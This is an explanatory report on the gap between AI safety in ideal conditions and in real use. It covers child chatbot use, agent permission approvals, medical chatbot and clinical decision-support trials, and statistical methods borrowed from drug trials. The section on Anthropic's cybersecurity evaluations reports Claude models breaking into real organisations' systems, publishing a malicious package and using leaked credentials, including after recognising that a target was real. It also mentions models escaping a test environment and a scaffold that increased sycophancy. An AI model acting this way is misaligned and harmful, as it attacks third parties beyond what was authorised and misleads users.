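The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or a companion app, which plays the part of a friend or partner. The share who had used one rose from 36% at age 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13.

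If the age limit kept many children out, use should jump at 13. It rose by 19 percentage points between ages 9 and 11 and by 18 points between 11 and 13, so there is no sign of a jump. But the figures for single ages are rough. If respondents were spread evenly across ages, each age had about 135, and each share could be off by about eight points.

"Nearly half" overstates regular use outside the rules. It includes children who tried a chatbot once, perhaps on a parent's account with the parent present, and children who used products that admit their age group. About a quarter (26%) of the 9-to-12s used AI at least weekly, which is a better guide to how many under-age users a safety test should allow for. The published findings don't include how many families switch on parental controls. Even if most families did, parents could only restrict the accounts they know about.

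### Uses that the product disclaims

Departures of this kind are the hardest to count, because they often depend on what a person does with the answer. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it lets people ask about their symptoms, so most of the health questions counted in a survey would be permitted use.

The closest thing to an adherence figure is the share of people in the KFF poll who didn't follow up with a provider, 42% for physical health and 58% for mental health. That share includes people who didn't need a doctor and misses people who changed their medication on a chatbot's advice and saw a doctor afterwards.

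The evidence on emotional support is even vaguer. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most children say they use chatbots for help with homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Some of them want distraction, and others may have nobody else to tell. A developer that says its chatbot is no substitute for therapy would need to know how many have nobody else to tell, but asking children when they use chatbots doesn't separate the two groups.

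### When the developer departs from its own conditions

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. To measure what the model itself can do, Anthropic switches off the safeguards that block hacking in the public product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

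An outside firm, Irregular, built some of the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the open internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed the problem until July 2026. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed it sooner.

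Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, in seven runs altogether:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model then used.
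- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The search covered 141,006 runs and found the first three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The seven runs include only those with break-ins. The departure from the protocol was wider, because every run with an open connection violated it, including any in which the model never used the connection.

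In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been given false information. It revised this view in a September alignment assessment, attributing the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness as well. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran it from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real and assumed it was a legitimate target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

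The September account makes the models look worse, but the misconfiguration still matters just as much. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looks similar but belongs in a different category. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access as part of its protocol.

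Much less is known about firms that build on a developer's model. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API, the interface its customers build on. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. The other 27% doesn't measure how often firms break the rules, because most uses don't require a reviewer, and a customer may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. To estimate how many firms break the rule on high-risk advice, Anthropic would have to know which actions the rule covers and what happened to the output afterwards.

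### Why people depart

Agent developers tend to cite effort first as the explanation. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who get tired of approving mundane network calls and switch off the restrictions, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If effort were the full explanation, people who face fewer requests should answer them more carefully.

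Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in this group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

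The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them. Participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan's groups differed in more than the number of requests, and the total time people spent, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower. So the experiment shows that a moderate cut in the number of requests is not enough to make people careful, but it doesn't show that effort is irrelevant.

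The evidence for habit is stronger. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so habit formed during the session can't account for most of the failures, though testers may have already had the habit when they arrived.

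Comparing the two experiments suggests that how well people supervise an agent also depends on how often it does something wrong. The figures for Yan's rule-writing group imply that it blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, and that the group approving each action blocked about 60%. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions rather than shell commands, which must have helped. But 7 of the 18 actions they saw were also bad, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one bad action in a whole session. If people check more carefully when they often find something to refuse, supervision will be weakest with an agent that is nearly always right, much as drivers pay less attention when a car steers itself well.

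Trust built by good results would work in the same direction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. The doubling of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users is consistent with this, and Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. But the people who reach 750 sessions are the most enthusiastic users and may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked.

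Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for careless approval. Wu and colleagues asked whether respondents knew of any security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association held after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

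Some instructions are also impractical, so they are partly to blame when people don't follow them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had three hours to deliver some work and planned to ship it unread if it passed a test. Some people in the KFF poll had no doctor to check with.

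### Warnings and changes in design

Warnings seem to have little effect in these data. The command that turns off all of Claude Code's permission requests contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", yet a quarter of sessions start in that mode. A stated minimum age of 13 has no visible effect on when children start. Neither finding comes from an experiment, so warnings may still deter some people.

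Giving people something concrete to judge seems to work better. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Part of the gap exists because people turn down plans they merely dislike, but the high rejection rate still indicates that they read the plans. Wu and colleagues found something similar among developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file. These developers were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data, without close review. This is a correlation, and cautious people may be more inclined both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

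The biggest design change is that users have to approve fewer actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a separate model checks each risky action in place of the user. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%. With OpenAI's equivalent, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than before. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer in the coding tool Cursor, where only about 7% of chats are now interrupted at all.

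These systems remove the instruction to review each request, so a user who never read the requests now complies by doing nothing. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user did before. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In an early evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. For someone who had turned off all the checks, it is a large improvement. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely, but doesn't say how many did so before or after the change.

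## How much safety is lost between ideal use and real use?

The most direct measurement comes from a randomised study of medical advice by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave the same ten medical problems to language models alone and to members of the public using those models. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, though only part of that gap is a loss of safety.

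### A chatbot with and without its users

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, one of which describes a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups had to consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per scenario. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined the problem was their own, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each person completed at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

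| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer contains a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

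The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what action to take. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

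Choosing the right action matters more for safety than naming the condition. Someone with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) who calls an ambulance has done the right thing, even if they have never heard of the condition. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so much of the danger was present before users were involved. With users, accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, compared with at least 60 for naming a condition. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could have been chance. People using the chatbots also didn't make detectably worse choices than people using their usual sources, although with 600 answers per group the study could easily have missed a difference of five points.

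### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model made its suggestions, and at least another 34 were lost between those suggestions and the user's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In 7 of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. One user seems to have held back information to test the model's answer.

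The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the worst case, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that a small change of wording would matter, so it would be wrong to call this a user error.

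The larger loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. This isn't very surprising, because choosing among possible conditions takes medical training that laypeople don't have.

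Across scenarios, the models' scores on a standard benchmark were largely unrelated to their users' results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

In 300 further conversations, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, which were language models told to play the patient. The simulated users did better than people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

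The simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios were hardest for people. A good guide could have been useful even if it was too optimistic about how well people would do. In scenarios where simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing an action, real users did only about 3 points better, and for naming conditions no relationship appeared. But with ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough (the margins are between 0.25 and 0.51 on slopes where 1 would be a perfect match), so a modest relationship could have been missed. The result also covers only one way of prompting a simulated user, and others may do better.

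### What the comparison measures

The 94.9% comes from a model that received a complete description written by doctors and then answered the question itself. The 34.5% comes from participants who had no protocol to follow, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of ignoring instructions. Even a patient who followed instructions perfectly could not supply a description as complete as the doctors', because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

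Measuring a per-protocol effect would require defining a protocol, such as "answer all of the chatbot's questions and act on its most urgent suggestion". If all users followed it fully, the result would probably fall between the two figures.

The comparison between the chatbot groups and the control group is closer to an intention-to-treat effect, except that participants had to use the chatbot, whereas people with an app on their phone can ignore it. Bean and colleagues also replaced 98 participants because the model timed out. Replacing them makes sense when the fault is in the experiment's own platform, but in a trial of a real product, an outage would be part of what people get with access.

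Role-play could have made participants do better or worse than real patients. They earned £2.25 and had no symptoms, so they had less reason to persist than a frightened patient would. But they also had a clear written account of the problem and were not in pain. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the study leaves out urgency and stress. Role-play should matter less for the comparison with the control group, because its members were also role-playing.

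The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, and Bean and colleagues say rarer ones might give different results. A small trial of medical students suggests they might. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students could recognise a good answer, and the cases were hard enough that they needed one. The trial can't show which of these explains the improvement, but it does show that a model's accuracy isn't always lost when a person uses it.

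### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now far behind the best. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether users will get better results. In *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, a family doctor who worked on the study argues that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

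Mount Sinai's warning about ChatGPT Health was based on the best-known of the newer tests. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) used 60 written cases, made from 30 scenarios with and without findings such as lab results. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots that patients use, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

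No patients took part in that test, so it measures only the model's performance and can't show whether the gap between a model and its users has narrowed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered their test conservative because real patients leave things out. Patients also describe sensations indirectly and stress the wrong symptoms, but a chatbot can ask them follow-up questions, which a fixed case doesn't allow. The paper's two replications found that the test's format changes how a model behaves, but they did not support the conclusion that ordinary conversation would fix the errors.

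Several groups are now working on the first of the two losses, the information that never reaches the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", because most tests begin with a case that somebody has already put into medical form. Doctors close that gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66. It therefore examines whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* argues that the best reply to a vague question may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning. Sayres and colleagues at Google (2025) ran three interview studies and one quantitative study on how people respond when a chatbot asks for context about their own health questions.

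Better questions would help, but Bean and colleagues' figures suggest a limit. In the study, users' final answers contained a relevant condition at most about half as often as their conversations did. Suppose a model always got the information it needed and suggested a relevant condition 95% of the time. If the ratio stayed the same, just under half of final answers would contain one, about the same as in the control group, which had no chatbot. Beating an internet search would also require presenting the answer better, for example by putting the most dangerous possibility first and saying plainly what to do about it.

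So there is no good evidence yet on whether the gap has narrowed or stayed the same. Answering that directly would take another randomised trial with real people and current models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is one such trial, and compares a language model with an ordinary internet search. The registry lists it as completed, but its results don't seem to be public. In a new trial, many people in a control group allowed to use "any source" would now open a chatbot, a problem that Bean and colleagues largely avoided in 2024.

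### The same model with clinicians

GPT-4o did not help the British public in Bean and colleagues' study. AI Consult uses the same model to check the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship.

The first version of the tool ran only when a clinician clicked a button. In an audit of 100 randomly selected cases, Penda's quality team rated 85 of the tool's outputs as good or outstanding and found none that were unsafe. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge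 before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this second version. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The diagnostic improvement amounts to about one fewer error for every 18 visits. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, conclude that the results required both this active support and a design that fitted the clinic's routine.

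That is plausible, but the study can't show how much the support contributed. Penda was also still improving the tool during the initial period, so clinicians in the later visits had both a better tool and more encouragement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

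A randomised trial published in June 2026 tested the effect on patients more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly distributed, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

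AI Consult did improve the clinicians' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a British research centre involved in the trial, presents this as better decision-making. Some of the improvement may only be better record-keeping, since a tool that reads notes and interrupts clinicians when something is missing should produce fuller notes. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Individual patients may still have benefited. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch signs of an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

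Agweyu and colleagues also measured how often clinicians followed the tool's advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts, which clinicians could not miss, and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4%.

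The trial doesn't show whether patients would have done better if clinicians had always followed the tool's good advice. Its per-protocol odds ratio is also 0.77, but that analysis includes exactly the same patients in the AI group as the intention-to-treat analysis and drops only 33 from the control group, so it can't reflect whether clinicians followed the advice. The intention-to-treat analysis isn't strictly intention-to-treat, because it leaves out 254 patients who saw more than one clinician.

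Real use was about as safe as the early audit had suggested. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, even though the panel rated 4.2% of the red-alert advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians who don't follow advice automatically may have stopped some of that bad advice from reaching patients, while also leaving much of the good advice unused. But the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm. Deaths and hospital stays affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.30 to 1.94) allows for nearly double the odds with AI.

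Low uptake is common with clinical AI. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews a trial of 238 physicians, some of whom were given one of two products that listen to appointments and draft the notes. Physicians with access used the software in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it. One product reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no clear effect. In this trial, low use mostly meant that physicians saved less time. If a tool meant to catch dangerous errors were used as rarely, most patients would be unprotected.

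### Losses that no user causes

A system can also do worse in practice even when everybody uses it correctly. Lobentanzer describes a widely used American model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the model always ranks patients with sepsis above those without it. In an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63. At a threshold that hospitals might use for alerts, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so following every alert would not have helped those patients.

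OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In its example, a chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The user may not have broken any instructions. A benchmark that scores only single replies to single messages can't detect this failure, however many messages it includes. Bean and colleagues saw a milder version in two of their 30 transcripts, where a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

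A firm that builds a model into its product can also change how safely the model behaves. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports 62,808 results from testing six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model was tested alone and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work on a task. Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety scores by no more than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts for separate copies of the model to handle, lowered them by 7.3 points.

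Much of that drop came from the test itself. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually lost the list of possible answers, so the models had to respond without seeing them. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. Format alone also had a large effect on a benchmark of social bias, where models gave safe answers to 83.0% of questions in multiple-choice form and 99.2% when they answered the same questions in their own words. Since people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, ordinary use may be safer here than the published score suggests.

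Some effects of configuration were real, and they differed between models. The scaffold that split up tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 much more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while the same scaffold raised Llama 4's share from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across all six models improved slightly, so a firm that relied on it might have chosen a model that got worse.

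The wording of a firm's own instructions also affected scores. When the instructions included a request to "analyse for biases" and reconsider the answer, scores on the bias benchmark fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for a model from Mistral. The models had mostly been right the first time, and the request led them to change correct answers. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, where they made more mistakes, a similar request improved scores. These were controlled set-ups, not commercial products, and the benchmarks are rough proxies for harm. Still, a firm could add such a line as a precaution and make its product less safe than the version the developer tested.

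## When does an average over actual users hide harm?

In most of the studies in the last section, a system looked worse once real people used it. But averaging over actual users can also make a system look safer than it is, because the average includes people who hardly use it and so experience little harm from it.

Suppose researchers assign a drug to half of the people in a trial, and 40% of that half never take it. The group assigned the drug has 20% more heart attacks than the control group. The whole excess comes from the 60% who took the drug, as with the complier average causal effect. If takers and non-takers started with the same risk, the excess among takers is 0.20/0.60, or about 33%. It is larger if non-takers are in worse health, as the Coronary Drug Project suggests they often are. If non-takers have twice the takers' risk without the drug, the excess among takers is about 47%.

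Benefits shrink in the same way, which is why trialists often call the intention-to-treat effect conservative. A drug that shows a benefit even though many people skipped it probably does at least as much good for those who take it. But the same shrinkage makes a harm look smaller than it is for those who take the drug, so the estimate is not conservative about risks.

An average over actual users hides harm mainly when the harm takes more use, skill or persistence than most people bring. Deliberate misuse is the clearest case. But some departures from the protocol cause harm, such as relying too much on a chatbot. The average includes that harm, while a per-protocol estimate leaves it out.

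Even when everybody follows the instructions, an average can hide harm if a product helps most people and hurts a few. In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 people would reach hospital too late in an emergency without a chatbot. The chatbot lowers that risk to 3% for 900 of them and raises it to 20% for the other 100, because its answers reassure them too much. Late arrivals fall from 50 to 47, so the chatbot looks slightly beneficial even though it has quadrupled the risk for 100 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming the subgroups that matter before a trial starts. Testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect.

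### Safety trials of diabetes drugs

FDA guidance from 2008 required the makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a serious increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.3. Shortly before Wang, Berlin and colleagues (2015) wrote *Causal inference methods to assess safety upper bounds in randomized trials*, two large trials reported results. In both, about 20% of participants stopped treatment early, and both drugs passed on an intention-to-treat analysis.

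Wang and colleagues, who all worked for Johnson & Johnson or its drug subsidiary Janssen, simulated such trials to find out how much this kind of non-adherence matters. Each trial had 10,000 participants and continued until 611 of them had suffered one of these events. The researchers set the drug's true effect, the share of people who strayed from their assigned treatment, and how much those people's risk differed from everyone else's. They ran each combination 1,000 times and analysed the results both by intention-to-treat and with methods that correct for non-adherence by extending the complier average causal effect to the timing of events.

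The table shows how often a drug failed the 1.3 test. The true effect is a hazard ratio, which compares the event rates in the two groups. The corrected figures for the two harmless drugs come from simulations in which people who didn't take the drug, or stopped early, had twice the usual risk.

| True effect of the drug | Fails on intention-to-treat | Fails on the corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
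| 30% more events (1.3) | Over 80% in most settings, 62% in the worst | About 97% |
| No effect (1.0) | About 10% | About 46% |
| 10% fewer events (0.9) | Under 2% | About 20% |

The intention-to-treat analysis did worst when 40% of participants never took the drug and those people had twice the usual risk. In that case, a drug that raised the event rate by 30% passed 38% of the time, compared with about 2.5% under full adherence. The corrected analysis caught nearly all of these drugs but also failed close to half of the harmless ones.

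The false alarms come from the width of the corrected intervals. Dividing an estimate by 0.6 also divides its margin of error by 0.6, so both grow by two-thirds. The evidence that the drug has any effect is no stronger, but the wider interval is more likely to cross the limit, which hasn't changed. For a harmless drug, an intention-to-treat interval that reaches an 18% increase passes, but after the correction it reaches roughly 30% and fails.

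The correction is right on average, but Wang and colleagues advise weighing that against its large variance before using it to decide whether a drug is safe. A regulator who relied on it alone would reject many safe drugs, while relying on intention-to-treat alone would sometimes lead to approving an unsafe one, and the mistake might not be apparent from the trial's figures. Running larger trials and getting more participants to take the drug both reduce these errors.

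### Showing that something is no worse

Many AI safety claims are that a model is no worse than an alternative. A developer may want to show that its new model causes no more harm than the old one, or helps a would-be attacker no more than a search engine does. Medical researchers test similar claims in non-inferiority trials, which compare a new treatment with an established one. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval rules out the possibility that it is worse by more than a set margin, such as 10 percentage points.

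Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that anything that makes the two groups' results more similar makes the new treatment more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. They reviewed 100 of these trials, published in five leading journals between January 2017 and May 2019. Of these, 86 concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior, and 82 used intention-to-treat alone as the primary analysis. In 38 of the trials, more than 10% of participants had not adhered to treatment.

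*Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* (2020), by the same researchers, measures this effect in simulations. The old treatment fails in 40% of patients and the new one in 50%, so the new one is worse by exactly the 10-point margin. When everyone takes their assigned treatment, the new one wrongly passes 2.5% of the time. If 10% of each group switches to the other treatment, the failure rates become 41% and 49%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. With 505 people in each group, this raises the chance of a wrong pass to as much as 10%.

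The main exception is when people who abandon the new treatment end up with nothing, or with something worse than either treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis then errs on the side of caution, because it makes the new treatment look worse than it is. Both outcomes are possible in an AI trial. A new symptom chatbot would look similar to the old one if participants gave up on it and returned to the old one, but it would look bad if they gave up and asked nobody.

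Excluding patients who didn't follow their assigned treatment doesn't solve the problem. Mo and colleagues describe a rheumatoid arthritis trial that compared continuous medication with reduced doses. In the reduced-dose group, 37% of patients stayed on continuous medication because their disease was poorly controlled. In the continuous group, 15% had their doses cut because they had mild disease or couldn't tolerate the side effects. A naive per-protocol analysis would compare mostly milder cases on reduced doses with mostly more severe cases on full doses, which favours the reduced dose. The intention-to-treat analysis also favours it, because switching makes the groups' outcomes more similar. Reduced doses were non-inferior in both analyses, but both could be wrong in the same direction.

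In simulated data on short and long antibiotic courses for pneumonia, 25% of patients don't receive the course assigned to them, and doctors tend to give the short course to milder cases. With a margin of 10 percentage points, both standard analyses find the short course non-inferior. An analysis that weights patients by severity and by their doctor's habits does not. It estimates that mortality is 11.4 percentage points higher with the short course (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 19.5).

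Many statisticians have nevertheless considered per-protocol analysis more cautious in non-inferiority trials. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues tested this belief in *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* (2021), using 164 comparisons from 154 antibiotic trials. They called an analysis more cautious if its confidence interval extended to a worse result for the new treatment. Intention-to-treat was more cautious in 56.1% of comparisons and per-protocol in 43.9%. The two analyses led to the same conclusion about non-inferiority in 87.2% of comparisons. The new treatment passed only on intention-to-treat in 7 comparisons and only on per-protocol in 12.

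This result is mostly due to arithmetic. Treatment succeeded in a median of 89% of the patients in the per-protocol analyses, but in only 44% of those whom the analyses had dropped. Adding the dropped patients back moves the success rate closer to 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so the intervals become wider (a median of 13.3 points across, compared with 12.4). The estimates themselves showed no consistent shift in either direction. Intention-to-treat was therefore slightly more cautious in these trials because it was less precise, which is a poor reason to expect more caution from it elsewhere.

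Regulators haven't settled on how to analyze non-inferiority trials. According to Bai and colleagues, the FDA recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis for antibiotic non-inferiority trials, while the European Medicines Agency wants intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses to have equal status. Mo and colleagues report that the FDA's 2016 general guidance on non-inferiority trials warns against intention-to-treat without recommending an alternative.

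If each new treatment in a series of such trials only has to be nearly as good as the last, care can get worse step by step even though each trial looks acceptable, a process known as "biocreep". In a simulated series of four trials in which 30% of each group switched, a treatment 40% less effective than the original had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor runs a similar risk, which it can avoid by comparing every model with the same baseline.

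### A laboratory trial with novices

An uplift study measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. In a study of misuse, a result of "no difference" is good news for the developer, so the problems of non-inferiority trials apply. The largest public study of this kind in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Active Site.

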